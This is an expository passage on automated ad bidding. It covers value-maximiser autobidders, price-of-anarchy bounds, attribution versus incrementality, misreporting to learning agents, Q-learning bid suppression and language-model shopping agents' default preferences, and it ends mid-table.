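subject to Σ pⱼxⱼ ≤ B and Σ vⱼxⱼ ≥ τ Σ pⱼxⱼ

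where vⱼ is the value of winning auction j, pⱼ is its price, and xⱼ is 1 if the autobidder wins and 0 if it loses. B is the budget and τ is the return-on-spend target. Spending appears in the two limits but not in the goal, so the software has no reason to save money unless a limit forces it to. Economists call such a bidder a value maximiser. A profit maximiser would instead maximise the sum of (vⱼ − pⱼ)xⱼ.

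In second-price auctions, one number is enough to solve this problem. The autobidder multiplies every value by the same factor k and bids kvⱼ. It then wins each auction whose price is below k times its value, which gives it the opportunities with the most value per dollar. Raising k adds more opportunities, each dearer than the last, and the autobidder keeps raising it until the budget or the target stops it. The formula is

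k = (1 + α/τ) / (α + β)

where α and β are shadow prices. They measure how much more value the advertiser would get from one more dollar of room under the target and under the budget. A limit that makes no difference has a shadow price of zero. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019), in *Autobidding with Constraints*, proved that a rule of this kind is optimal, apart from a few auctions at the margin, if and only if the auction is truthful. In first-price auctions the bid also sets the price, so the best bid depends on value and competition in a more complicated way.

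Nobody knows the day's prices in advance, so the software adjusts k as it goes, lowering it when spending is too fast and raising it when spending is too slow. The 2024 survey reports that, when values and prices follow a stable pattern, good versions of this method fall short of the best possible result by an amount that grows only with the square root of the number of auctions. With four times as many auctions, the total shortfall doubles and the shortfall per auction halves.

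### The gap between the target and profit

An autobidder can cost the advertiser money even if it solves its problem perfectly. Suppose a shop earns $10, before advertising costs, from each conversion (a sale or other useful action that follows an ad). The shop sets a target of 125 per cent, and conversions become more expensive as it buys more of them.

| Conversions | Value | Cost | Return on spend | Profit |
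|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | $1,000 | $500 | 200% | $500 |
| Next 50 | $500 | $700 | 71% | −$200 |
| All 150 | $1,500 | $1,200 | 125% | $300 |

An owner who wanted the most profit would stop after the first 100 conversions and make $500. The autobidder buys all 150 because their average cost of $8 exactly meets the target. This reduces the shop's profit to $300, because the last 50 conversions cost $14 each, which is more than they are worth.

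One more of the expensive conversions costs $14, but its $10 of value raises the target's spending limit by $8, so it uses only $6 of the room under that limit. One dollar of room therefore buys a sixth of a conversion, worth $1.67. With α at 1.67, τ at 1.25 and no binding budget, the formula gives k = 1.4, so the autobidder bids $14 for conversions worth $10. A profit maximiser with enough money would set k to 1 and never pay more than $10.

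The owner would do better with a target of 200 per cent, which would make the autobidder stop after the first 100 conversions. To choose that target, she would need to know how fast her costs rise, but her dashboard shows only running totals and average costs (*Truthful Auctions for Automated Bidding in Online Advertising*, 2023). She sees 150 conversions at an average of $8 each, which looks comfortably profitable.

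She could find out more by experimenting. If she raised the target to 200 per cent and got 100 conversions for $500, she could work out that the other 50 had cost her $14 each. Demand and competition also change from week to week, so she would need to run each target for some time, or run both at once in different regions.

Some advertisers want what a value maximiser gives them. The extra 50 customers each reduce the shop's profit by $4, which is a good investment if each later brings in more than $4 of further business. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) notes that firms often fix an advertising budget first and then seek the greatest reach, and that the economic value of an ad is hard to measure. Platforms therefore have good reasons not to insist on a precise value for each click. But an owner who cares about this month's profit may take a target of 125 per cent to mean that every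 dollar she spends brings back at least $1.25, when the autobidder applies the target only to her average return.

### When every advertiser has an autobidder

When autobidders compete, one advertiser's overpayment can also take opportunities away from another. Suppose a luggage shop and a travel agency compete in two second-price auctions for ads, one shown to someone searching for suitcases and the other to someone searching for flights. Both have set a target of 100 per cent, so each autobidder may spend up to the total value of the ads it wins. The numbers are scaled up from an example in the 2019 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues.

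| | Suitcase search | Flight search |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the luggage shop | $90 | $11 |
| Value to the travel agency | $0 | $100 |
| Luggage shop's bid (11 times value) | $990 | $121 |
| Travel agency's bid (1.005 times value) | $0 | $100.50 |

The luggage shop wins both auctions. It pays nothing for the suitcase search, where it has no rival, and $100.50 for the flight search. The two are worth $101 to it in total, so it meets its target. The travel agency cannot outbid it for the flight search, because it would have to pay $121 for something worth $100. This is an equilibrium, because neither autobidder can improve its result while the other's bids stay the same.

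The two ads produce $101 of value, whereas they would have produced $190 if each had gone to the advertiser that valued it most. If both advertisers had bid their values, the luggage shop would have won the suitcase search for nothing and the travel agency would have won the flight search for $11, leaving them a combined profit of $179. With these autobidders, their combined profit is only 50 cents, and the platform's revenue rises from $11 to $100.50.

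#### Why at least half survives

The price of anarchy measures how bad such outcomes can become. It is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium, and in this example it is at least 190/101, or about 1.88. Researchers usually measure welfare here by liquid welfare, which counts each advertiser's value only up to the most that its settings would allow it to pay. That limit is its budget or its total value divided by its target, whichever is lower. In the example, liquid welfare equals total value.

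The 2019 paper proved that the price of anarchy in parallel second-price auctions is at most 2, so even the worst equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible liquid welfare. In the example, the price of anarchy gets closer to 2 as the luggage shop's value for the flight search shrinks towards zero and its value for the suitcase search approaches $100.

The proof is short when every advertiser has a target of 100 per cent and no budget. An autobidder then always bids at least its value, since winning at a price below value can never break the target. In some auctions, the equilibrium winner is also the winner under the best allocation, and the value there is part of the equilibrium's welfare. In each of the others, the advertiser who would win under the best allocation bid at least its value and lost, so the winner paid at least that much. These losers' combined value is therefore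 at most the winners' total spending, which the targets keep at or below the equilibrium's welfare. The best possible welfare is the sum of the values from these two groups of auctions. Neither exceeds the equilibrium's welfare, so the best possible welfare is at most twice as large.

This result compares the market with a perfect allocation, not with what advertisers would have achieved by setting their own bids, so it cannot show whether autobidders made the market better or worse.

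#### First-price auctions and budgets

Colini-Baldeschi and his co-authors later extended the analysis to first-price auctions. They proved that the bound is still 2 if all the bidders are value maximisers, but rises to about 2.19 if some are profit maximisers. Their result also covers regret-minimising agents, which are learning programs that in the long run do about as well as the best single fixed action would have. This makes the result more realistic, because real autobidders learn from repeated auctions and do not calculate an equilibrium.

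The version published in January 2026, *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets*, adds budgets and allows for bidders between the two types. Each bidder maximises value minus t times spending, where t is 0 for a value maximiser and 1 for a profit maximiser. The bound stays at 2 if no bidder's t exceeds about 0.8, then rises gradually to 2.19.

Dütting, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping*, found a bound of 2 in auctions where one shop can fill several places on the same page with different products. Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis (2026), in *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*, studied profit maximisers with fixed budgets in several settings, including the generalised second-price auction for positions on a search page, where each winner's price per click is the bid of the advertiser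 ranked just below.

| Auction | Bidders | Price of anarchy | Guaranteed share of the best liquid welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Value maximisers | 2 | 50% |
| First-price | Value maximisers | 2 | 50% |
| First-price | Value and profit maximisers | 2.19 | 46% |
| Sponsored shopping | Value maximisers, one multiplier each | 2 | 50% |
| Generalised second-price | Profit maximisers with budgets | 2.58 | 39% |
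| First-price | Value maximisers with budgets, one multiplier each | No limit | None |

The last row, which Kroll and colleagues report from earlier research, shows that using one multiplier for all bids, though convenient, can remove the guarantee. In first-price auctions, an autobidder that follows this rule cannot raise its bid in one auction without paying more in all the others it is winning. A tight budget may therefore keep it out of auctions where it would be the best match. If value maximisers can bid separately in each auction, the bound returns to 2 even with budgets.

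Platforms can also improve the guarantee by setting reserve prices, the lowest bids they will accept. A reserve price of $45 on the suitcase search would leave the luggage shop with at most $56 to spend on the flight search, so it could no longer outbid the travel agency. For value maximisers in first-price auctions, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues show that reserve prices of at least half the highest price the platform could charge would raise the guaranteed share from one half to two thirds. But reserve prices can raise what advertisers pay, so they may not be better off even if the allocation improves.

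#### Finding a good equilibrium

The same market can have several equilibria, some much better than others, and a platform might hope to steer autobidders towards a good one. There is probably no efficient general way to do this. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that even deciding whether a market has an equilibrium noticeably better than the guaranteed half of the maximum possible welfare is NP-hard. No known method therefore solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists expect that none ever will.

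The proof constructs markets in which autobidders behave like the parts of a logic circuit, where a high multiplier represents "true" and a low one "false". Real markets need not resemble these, and many may reach good equilibria without help. Still, Anagnostides and colleagues call a guarantee of one half "hardly reassuring" in an industry where global advertising spending passed $1 trillion in 2024.

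Autobidders may also never settle into an equilibrium. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* builds on earlier work in which the bids of even simple autobidders kept cycling. Some learning rules still achieve at least half of the best liquid welfare when bids do not settle. But liquid welfare is totaled across the whole market over many rounds, so one advertiser's results could swing widely while her product and settings stayed the same. Most of these results also take advertisers' targets as given, although an advertiser may sometimes gain by entering a false one.

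### Liquid welfare is not advertisers' profit

These two measures differ widely for the shop with the 125 per cent target. With 100 conversions, its liquid welfare is $1,000 divided by 1.25, or $800. With 150 conversions, it is $1,200. The autobidder's extra purchases raise the shop's liquid welfare by $400 but reduce its profit by $200.

The $1,200 is also what the shop pays. The survey by Aggarwal and colleagues explains that an advertiser that keeps to its limits never pays more than its liquid welfare, and pays all of it when its budget or target binds. If every advertiser pays the full amount, total liquid welfare equals the platform's revenue. The survey gives this as one reason researchers who study value maximisers focus on liquid welfare. The measure is useful to a platform and shows whether ads go to the advertisers that value them most, but it cannot show how much of the value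 those advertisers keep.

The target gives shops some protection. At 125 per cent, a shop always keeps at least a fifth of the value its ads bring in. But the platform usually measures that value, and it may count sales that would have happened without the ads.

### Sales that would have happened anyway

Platforms typically credit an ad with a sale if the customer saw or clicked on the ad before buying, but advertisers care about incremental sales, the ones that the ad caused. Researchers measure these by showing the ad to one randomly chosen group, withholding it from another, and comparing how much each group buys.

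An autobidder that seeks sales credited to its ads may target the wrong people. In a hypothetical example, a shop can advertise to 1,000 past customers or 1,000 new visitors, and each sale is worth $10.

| | Past customers | New visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers if they see the ad | 105 | 20 |
| Buyers if they do not | 100 | 10 |
| Credited value | $1,050 | $200 |
| Value the ad adds | $50 | $100 |
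| Cost of the ads | $80 | $80 |
| Return on the dashboard | 1,313% | 250% |
| Profit from the ads | −$30 | $20 |

With an $80 budget, the autobidder would spend all of it on the past customers. The shop would lose $30, but its dashboard would show a return of more than $13 for every dollar spent.

*Incentive Misalignments in Programmatic Advertising* (Frick, Belo and Telang, 2023) reports a randomised field experiment with 208,538 consumers. A firm had left the bidding to an ad platform in a retargeting campaign, which shows ads to people who have already visited the firm's website. The platform's contract rewarded it for favouring people who were likely to buy, and it did favour them. The researchers found no evidence that the ads worked better on these people, and calculated that the platform's bidding reduced both the firm's profit and total welfare.

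In their model, the problem does not arise if likely buyers respond more strongly to ads than other people do, because the platform and the firm then want to reach the same consumers. The firm cannot tell from credited sales alone whether this is true. Frick and colleagues suggest that the firm estimate the effect of ads on each consumer and let the platform bid only for those who would be profitable to advertise to.

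Other experiments have tested the ads rather than the software that bids for them. The best known took place at eBay, where Blake, Nosko and Tadelis found that ads on searches containing the company's own name brought almost no extra traffic. They also stopped eBay's Google search ads in some cities but not in others. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) warns that the findings may apply only to companies in a similar position. Most people who type "eBay" into a search engine will reach the site without an ad, but this is not true of a shop they have never heard of.

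Retargeting has also performed poorly elsewhere. The American Marketing Association's *Ad Retargeting Is Overrated* describes a large field experiment on Google's and Facebook's ad networks for a boxed-mattress company. It recommends that advertisers limit how often they show retargeted ads and consider moving money to people who have not yet visited their sites.

#### What the platforms report

Platforms' own studies are more favourable. Yang and colleagues, who all worked at Baidu, ran online tests and a longer-term experiment on the company's live traffic. They report that Baidu's automated system significantly improved advertisers' results, users' experience and the company's revenue. The system also chose whom to target and designed the ads, so the improvement does not come from bidding alone. Baidu counts a conversion whenever somebody acts after clicking an ad, so a rise in conversions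 may include sales the advertisers would have made anyway.

*Incrementality Testing in Programmatic Advertising*, a Yahoo paper, found that credited sales can also be too low. The usual method of counting, which gives all the credit to the last ad a customer encountered, undervalued an insurance company's display ads and similar formats by 87 per cent compared with a randomised test. Such ads may interest somebody who later clicks on a search ad and buys, in which case the search ad gets the credit. An autobidder that relied on this method would spend too little on the earlier ads. The figure comes from a single advertiser, and Yahoo sells such ads.

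Competition between platforms gives advertisers some protection. Baidu's researchers say that a platform must offer a competitive return to stop advertisers from moving their budgets elsewhere. But advertisers compare the returns they can see, so money may flow to a platform that claims credit for sales that would have happened anyway rather than to one that generates more additional sales. Advertisers can also lose through product prices. Saremi and Subramanian (2025), in *Automated Targeted Bidding for Sponsored Ads on E-Commerce Platforms*, analyse a model in which automated bidding weakens price competition between sellers, and find that the platform benefits while the sellers' gains may shrink.

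There is little independent evidence on autobidders. Frick and colleagues studied one firm and one kind of campaign, and the eBay experiments did not test an autobidder. Neither compared the same advertisers' profits before and after they adopted automated bidding, as Rossi and Utkus did with investors' portfolios at Vanguard. Small businesses may gain a lot from automation, since they have the least time and skill to set bids themselves, but these experiments do not measure that gain.

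#### Why advertisers rarely find out

Large advertisers can run their own experiments. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* reports that the major platforms increasingly offer free tools for this, though sometimes only to advertisers above a certain size.

Even with such a tool, a small shop would struggle to get an answer. In the made-up example, the ad raised purchases among past customers from 10 to 10.5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the shop would need about 58,000 people in each group. Detecting the rise from 1 to 2 per cent among new visitors would require only about 2,300 in each group. The shop would therefore find it hardest to measure the effect of the ads on which it was losing money. Yahoo says its experimental design can reduce the advertising budget needed for a reliable result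 by up to 85 per cent. That would help, but many small shops would still have too few customers.

Lewis and Wong (2018), in *Incrementality Bidding & Attribution*, proposed bidding software that would randomise some of its bids, estimate how much each ad changes the chance of a sale, and bid according to that change. For example, if it valued ads to past customers at $50 and ads to new visitors at $100, then at a price of $80 it would buy only the ads to new visitors. A platform could pool data from many small advertisers to make these estimates, but each advertiser would then have to trust the platform's estimate of the effect of its own ads.

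## Whether to tell your own agent the truth

An advertiser can enter any target she likes in her autobidder. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) showed that when the other users have agents too, a user is often better off giving her own agent false figures.

### A game between users

In the paper's model, each user reports private information, such as her costs or how much a click is worth to her, to a regret-minimising agent. The agents then play the same game against each other many times, and each tries to maximise its user's payoff as calculated from her report. A user's actual welfare depends on her true costs or values and on the average outcome over all rounds. Each report can change what every agent does, so the users are also playing a game with one another, in which their only moves are their reports.

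An agent calculates its regret from the actions its rivals actually took. The calculation doesn't account for the fact that the rivals are learning too, and might have acted differently if the agent's user had reported something else. So the agent never gives up profit now to make a rival compete less aggressively later. A user who understands how the agents learn can sometimes make a rival do this by submitting a false report.

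Kolumbus and Nisan call the game between users manipulation-free if truthful reports form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no user can gain by misreporting while everyone else tells the truth.

### Two firms that choose their output

One of their examples has two firms that make the same product at a cost of 1/2 per unit. The market price is 1 minus the firms' total output. Each firm reports its unit cost to its agent, which decides how much to produce. In this game, the agents' average output converges to the Nash equilibrium for the reported costs. If the firms report x₁ and x₂, and both stay in the market, firm 1 produces

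q₁ = (1 + x₂ − 2x₁) / 3

and the price is (1 + x₁ + x₂) / 3. With truthful reports, each firm produces 1/6 and the price is 2/3. Each earns 1/6 on every unit, so its profit is 1/36.

Now suppose that firm 1 reports a cost of 3/8. Its agent raises output to 1/4, which would reduce the firm's profit to 1/48 if the rival kept producing 1/6. But the rival's agent cuts its output to 1/8, because high output is now less profitable. The price falls only to 5/8, and firm 1 earns 1/32. This is what it would earn if it could commit to its output before the rival chose, as in Stackelberg competition. The agent cannot make such a commitment by itself, but the false report has the same effect.

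The rival can do this too. Firm 1's best report is (2 − x₂) / 4, which is 3/8 if the rival reports honestly. When each firm chooses its best report given the other's, both report 2/5.

| | Both truthful | Only firm 1 misreports | Both misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported costs | 1/2 and 1/2 | 3/8 and 1/2 | 2/5 and 2/5 |
| Price | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.600 |
| Firm 1's profit | 0.028 (1/36) | 0.031 (1/32) | 0.020 (1/50) |
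| Firm 2's profit | 0.028 (1/36) | 0.016 (1/64) | 0.020 (1/50) |
| Buyers' surplus | 0.056 | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Total surplus | 0.111 | 0.117 | 0.120 |

The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains if it alone misreports, but when both do, their profits fall by 28 per cent. Buyers' surplus, the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid, rises by 44 per cent. Buyers gain more than the firms lose, so total surplus moves closer to its maximum of 0.125, which the market would reach if the price equalled the cost. When both firms misreport, they therefore harm themselves as the agents' users but benefit society as a whole.

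Kolumbus and Nisan prove that, for any two firms with constant unit costs and linear demand, equilibrium misreporting never raises the price. If both firms stay in the market, neither is better off than if both had reported truthfully. But a firm with much lower costs can gain by reporting a cost so low that its agent drives the rival out. The game is manipulation-free only if one firm would have produced nothing anyway or both have zero costs.

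Other games turn out differently. In a variant of matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, one user could raise her payoff from 1/5 to 1/3 if only she misreports. When both users misreport as well as they can, each earns what she would have earned if both had been truthful. In another game, misreporting leaves both users better off. So there is no general rule about whether users as a group lose by misleading their agents.

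### Reporting values in auctions

In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) found that users who bid through learning agents lose nothing by reporting their true values to those agents in first-price auctions, but may gain by misreporting them in second-price auctions. This reverses the textbook advice for people who bid directly, which is to bid one's true value in a second-price auction and less than that in a first-price auction.

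In one simulation, two agents bid repeatedly in second-price auctions for items worth 1 to the stronger user and 0.5 to the weaker. The stronger user's agent soon learns to bid above 0.5 and then always wins. The weaker user's agent now earns nothing whatever it bids, so it does not learn to prefer a bid of 0.5 to one of 0.1. Its bids stay spread over the whole range, and the stronger user pays about 0.27 on average instead of 0.5.

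When the price is this low, a user can gain by exaggerating her value. A user who values the item at 0.4 and tells her agent the truth will lose to a rival who values it at 0.5. If she reports 1 instead, her agent will win almost every time at an average price of about 0.27, so she gains about 0.13 per auction. The rival, who told the truth, gets almost nothing, and the item goes to the person who values it less. The price falls as her report rises, because her agent makes fewer low bids early on, which gives the rival's agent fewer chances to learn that high bids can be profitable.

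In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the stronger user's agent has a reason to bid lower. If it bids below 0.5, the weaker user's agent can win at a profit and learns to bid higher. The bids settle near 0.5, where the stronger user wins and pays about what the item is worth to the weaker user. A user's report then decides whether she wins but not what she pays, as in a textbook second-price auction. If the user with a value of 0.4 reported 1, she would win at a price of 0.5 and lose money.

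#### When the truth stops being safe

The first-price result covers two bidders with fixed values and assumes that their bids settle into a stable pattern. *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (2021) found that whether bids settle depends on how many bidders share the highest value. With three or more, the bids almost surely converge to an equilibrium, but with only one they may not.

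The result also requires agents to be mean-based, meaning that they rarely choose an action whose average past performance is clearly worse than another's. Low regret is not enough. Suppose two users both value the item at 1, and their agents move together through bids of 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73, with a coin toss deciding each tie. Each user earns an average of 0.271 per auction. Any fixed bid would have earned at most about 0.27 against the same rival bids, so neither agent has any regret, yet the average price is only 0.46. *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (2026) reports that for some distributions of values, agents can have low regret even when outcomes are far from the competitive one, no matter how finely bidders can adjust their bids.

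The result also fails when two ad places are sold at once. Kolumbus and Nisan analysed a first-price auction in which both users value a click at 1 and the lower place gets half as many clicks as the upper one. In equilibrium, one user reports the highest value she can and the other reports 0.54. Together they keep 89 per cent of the value of the ads, compared with 69 per cent if both tell the truth. The user with the high report does better than the other, but if both report high values, both lose money.

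Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024) report in *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* that users can gain by misreporting their values to mean-based agents, even in single-item first-price auctions, when those values vary between auctions, as they usually do. They add that nearly all recently proposed bidding algorithms are mean-based. A seller who knows that a buyer uses one can also exploit it by starting with a high reserve price and gradually lowering it.

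Their remedy is an agent based on gradient ascent, which adjusts its bidding slightly after each auction in the direction that would have increased profit. Over T auctions, misreporting to this agent can gain a user at most an amount proportional to the square root of T, so the gain per auction shrinks towards zero as T grows. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) shows how to convert any standard regret-minimising algorithm into one with similar protection. Kumar and colleagues' guarantee for users applies in hindsight, against the rival bids that actually occurred, so it does not clearly rule out the kind of gain in the output example, where a false report changes how the rival's agent behaves.

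### Reporting budgets and targets

Advertisers who use autobidders report a budget or a target more often than a value. Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, found that an advertiser who wants the most value within her true limits can sometimes gain by entering false ones, in both first-price and second-price auctions.

In one example, advertisers A and B have budgets of 20 and 49 and compete in four second-price auctions. Each autobidder uses one multiplier for all its bids.

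| | Search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 | Search 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to B | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

If both users report their true budgets, there is an equilibrium in which A's multiplier is 0.7 and B's is 0.91. A wins the first two searches, worth 42.1, and pays 19.11. If A instead reports a budget of 10, there is an equilibrium in which A's multiplier is 1 and B's is about 0.22. A then wins the first three searches, worth 72.1, and pays 10, so it gets 71 per cent more value for about half the money.

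This happens because A's higher bids raise the price of winning searches 3 and 4 together to 50, and B has only 49. B therefore settles for search 4 and bids little on the rest, which makes them cheap for A.

The better outcome is also an equilibrium when A reports the true budget, for example with multipliers of 1 and 0.3. The example therefore compares a bad equilibrium under the true report with a good one under the false report. Liaw and Zhu (2025) propose fairer comparisons in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*. A cautious advertiser compares the worst equilibrium under each report, and an optimistic one compares the best. They prove that in second-price auctions neither type of advertiser can gain by reporting a target cost per sale below the true one. They do not study budgets, and their proof covers only two advertisers if each autobidder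 uses a single multiplier.

Alimohammadi and colleagues also found conditions under which honesty is safe. In first-price auctions, advertisers cannot gain by reporting a false budget or target if every autobidder must use a single multiplier for all its bids, although they might gain by splitting a campaign into several with different limits. Advertisers also have less reason to misreport when they value the same searches, because competition for all of those searches is then strong.

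These results assume that advertisers want as much value as their limits allow, so they do not mean that a shop owner who wants profit should keep a target of 125 per cent. A higher target can earn her more even if no rival reacts.

### Learning bidders that settle on low bids

Prices can also stay low when every user tells the truth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated bidders that use Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method. Each bidder keeps a score for every possible bid, which estimates that bid's present and future payoff. It usually chooses the highest-scoring bid but occasionally tries another at random.

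Two such programs competed for items worth 1 to each of them, with bids from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The researchers ran the simulation 1,000 times, with a million auctions each time. In second-price auctions, both programs ended up bidding 0.95. In first-price auctions, the seller's average revenue was only 0.24.

Suppose both programs are bidding 0.30 in a first-price auction. One tries 0.35 and starts winning every time. The other keeps losing and tries different bids until it also reaches 0.35. Each again wins half the auctions but pays more than before, so the score for 0.35 falls below the old score for 0.30, and both drift back down. A second-price auction lacks this downward pull because a winner's own bid does not affect what it pays. The programs keep no record of their rival's past bids, so they cannot threaten or punish each other as members of a cartel would.

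The bidders' users gain from this and the seller loses. At an average price of 0.24, each user makes 0.38 per auction, compared with 0.025 at a price of 0.95. Total welfare is the same in both cases, since the item is worth 1 to whoever wins it.

Sellers can respond by giving bidders more information. When Banchio and Skrzypacz let the programs see the lowest bid that would have won, the programs could update the scores of all bids after each auction. The score for 0.30 then fell sharply as soon as the rival moved to 0.35, and bids rose to about 0.90. Google began to provide this information when its ad exchange adopted first-price auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that sharing the information could backfire if programs that remember past bids used it to coordinate.

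#### Would real bidders do the same?

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that a million rounds would take dozens of years if sellers change prices about once an hour. This objection is weaker in advertising, where a bidder that enters 10,000 auctions a day would reach a million in 100 days.

Low bids might also be temporary. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, found that in similar games between sellers, Q-learning programs without memory should eventually reach the competitive outcome if they explore enough. But the time this takes grows faster than exponentially when the programs give a lot of weight to the future, so low bids could last longer than any real market. Banchio and Skrzypacz saw almost the same low bids after 100 million auctions.

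Their market is much simpler than a real one, with two identical bidders whose values never change. Adding a third bidder made low bids harder to sustain, unless the programs gave even more weight to the future. Bids also rose when the researchers added outside bids at random.

The type of algorithm matters at least as much. When Kolumbus and Nisan simulated a first-price auction between two users who both valued the item at 1, their mean-based agents slowly raised their bids almost to 1. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves that two competing sellers' agents end up close to the competitive price if both learn to drop any price that has nearly always done worse than some other price. This result need not hold for Q-learning agents, which also count future payoffs and may pass up a profitable price cut that would start a price war. Nisan and Zerah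 therefore expect that sufficiently clever agents could still collude.

Kolumbus and Nisan cite data from large ad auctions showing that bids were broadly consistent with regret minimisation. This makes their models more realistic, but we cannot infer from it whether prices are competitive, since low regret is compatible with both high and low prices.

### Users who understand the agents and users who do not

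In the output example, an honest firm loses 44 per cent of its profit when its rival misreports, and in the second-price auction the honest user loses nearly everything. In both cases the honest user's agent performed well, because no fixed action would have done much better against what the rival's agent did. If she checked every decision, she would find nothing to correct. To learn that a false report would have earned her more, she would need to know how the rival's agent would have reacted to it, which her agent's records cannot show.

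Exploiting other users takes knowledge too. A report of 3/8 is firm 1's best choice only if the rival is honest and has a cost of 1/2. If firm 1 reported a cost of zero, its agent would push the price down to 1/2 and leave it with no profit. Large firms that can afford to study the agents will probably find profitable reports more often than small ones. Kumar and colleagues note that when an agent rewards misreporting, its users have to work out the best false report, so an agent that makes honest reporting nearly optimal should help small firms most.

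Users who only partly understand their agents may make themselves worse off. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which an AI agent helps someone write an email but tends to avoid humour. The user can overcome this tendency by exaggerating how much she wants a funny email. But the agent can also write emails that mix humour with professionalism, and if she doesn't know this, she may exaggerate and get an email she likes less than a mixed one.

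## Language-model agents that buy and negotiate

Users give an autobidder a number, such as a budget or a target, but they can instruct a language-model agent with a sentence. A sentence is easier to write and can describe any purchase, but it leaves most of the decision unspecified. The agent decides the rest according to the tendencies of its underlying model, which researchers have begun to measure.

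### From a sentence to a payment

A traveller might tell an agent, "Book me a hotel near the station for Friday, under $200." The agent searches a booking site, opens some of the listings, compares them, chooses one and pays. The agent's language model only produces text, so other software must show it each page and carry out the actions it chooses. In the shopping experiments in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the model received the visible part of a web page, wrote its reasoning and a short memory, and then picked one of nine actions, such as clicking, scrolling or filling in a box. It repeated this until it had put a product in the cart.

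How far an agent goes toward a purchase depends on instructions that the user may never see. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tests agents on five steps: recommend, shortlist, add to cart, check out and purchase. One set of instructions tells the agent that the user wants the purchase completed and does not want to be asked questions unless truly necessary.

Such an agent will rarely ask the traveller whether she would pay $30 more for free cancellation or a shorter walk. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, point out that agents never observe a user's preferences directly and must infer them from the prompt, earlier conversations, past behaviour and any demographic information they have. If none of these settles a trade-off, the agent follows the model's defaults.

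### Default attitudes to risk

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured one of these defaults in twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model chose between pairs of portfolios, described by their expected return and volatility, and had to answer with a single letter. The prompt gave no hint of how much risk the investor wanted. The researchers then estimated β for each model in the formula

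V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the volatility, both in per cent, and V is the value that the model's choices imply. A higher β means more aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk averse, but β ranged from 0.0031 to 0.0114.

This range is wide enough to change what users get. Suppose portfolio A has an expected return of 4 per cent and a volatility of 10 per cent, while portfolio B has an expected return of 9 per cent and a volatility of 30 per cent. The formula ranks B higher if β is below about 0.0058. GPT-4o has a β of about 0.007 and GPT-4o mini has one of about 0.004, so two models from the same company favour different portfolios. Neither would choose the same portfolio every time, because a language model normally draws its answer at random, with better odds for options it scores more highly. The estimates imply that GPT-4o would choose A about 60 per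 cent of the time and GPT-4o mini would choose B about two thirds of the time.

Multiplying these values of β by about 200 gives γ, the measure of risk aversion in the robo-adviser example. The models' values of γ run from about 0.6 to 2.3, so even the most cautious model would take too much risk for the client in that example, whose γ was 4. However, the models had to answer at once, and an agent that reasons first might choose differently.

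The models' choices also depended on how the options were presented. All twelve favoured a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk, and their rankings rarely contradicted each other. But when the portfolios labelled A and B were identical, nine of the models picked one letter over the other at least 95 per cent of the time on average. This does no harm when the options are identical. It is more worrying that adding a third portfolio, worse than both of the others, changed the odds between the first two when it should have made no difference. GPT-4o's average score on this test corresponds to a more than fivefold change in those odds. Such shifts matter mainly when two options are close, and a seller could in principle exploit them by listing a product that nobody would buy.

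Developers can change these defaults. Buchanan and Foster trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. But somebody first has to find out how much risk the user wants to take, which robo-advisers try to do with a questionnaire.

### What sways a shopping agent

Cherep and colleagues ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models in a simulated online shop. Each agent chose between two products of the same type with similar prices and ratings. In some trials, the researchers added a line to one product's page, such as "This product is a best seller!" Thirty people made the same kinds of choices for comparison. The table shows the percentage-point change in the chance of choosing a product.

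| | Viewed first | Higher rating | Lower price | Added line | Added line, with equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +17 | +62 | +25 | +13 | +53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 | +47 | +33 | +37 | +56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2 | +49 | +34 | +31 | +56 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +89 | +3 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| People | +4 | +5 | +9 | +10 | Not tested |

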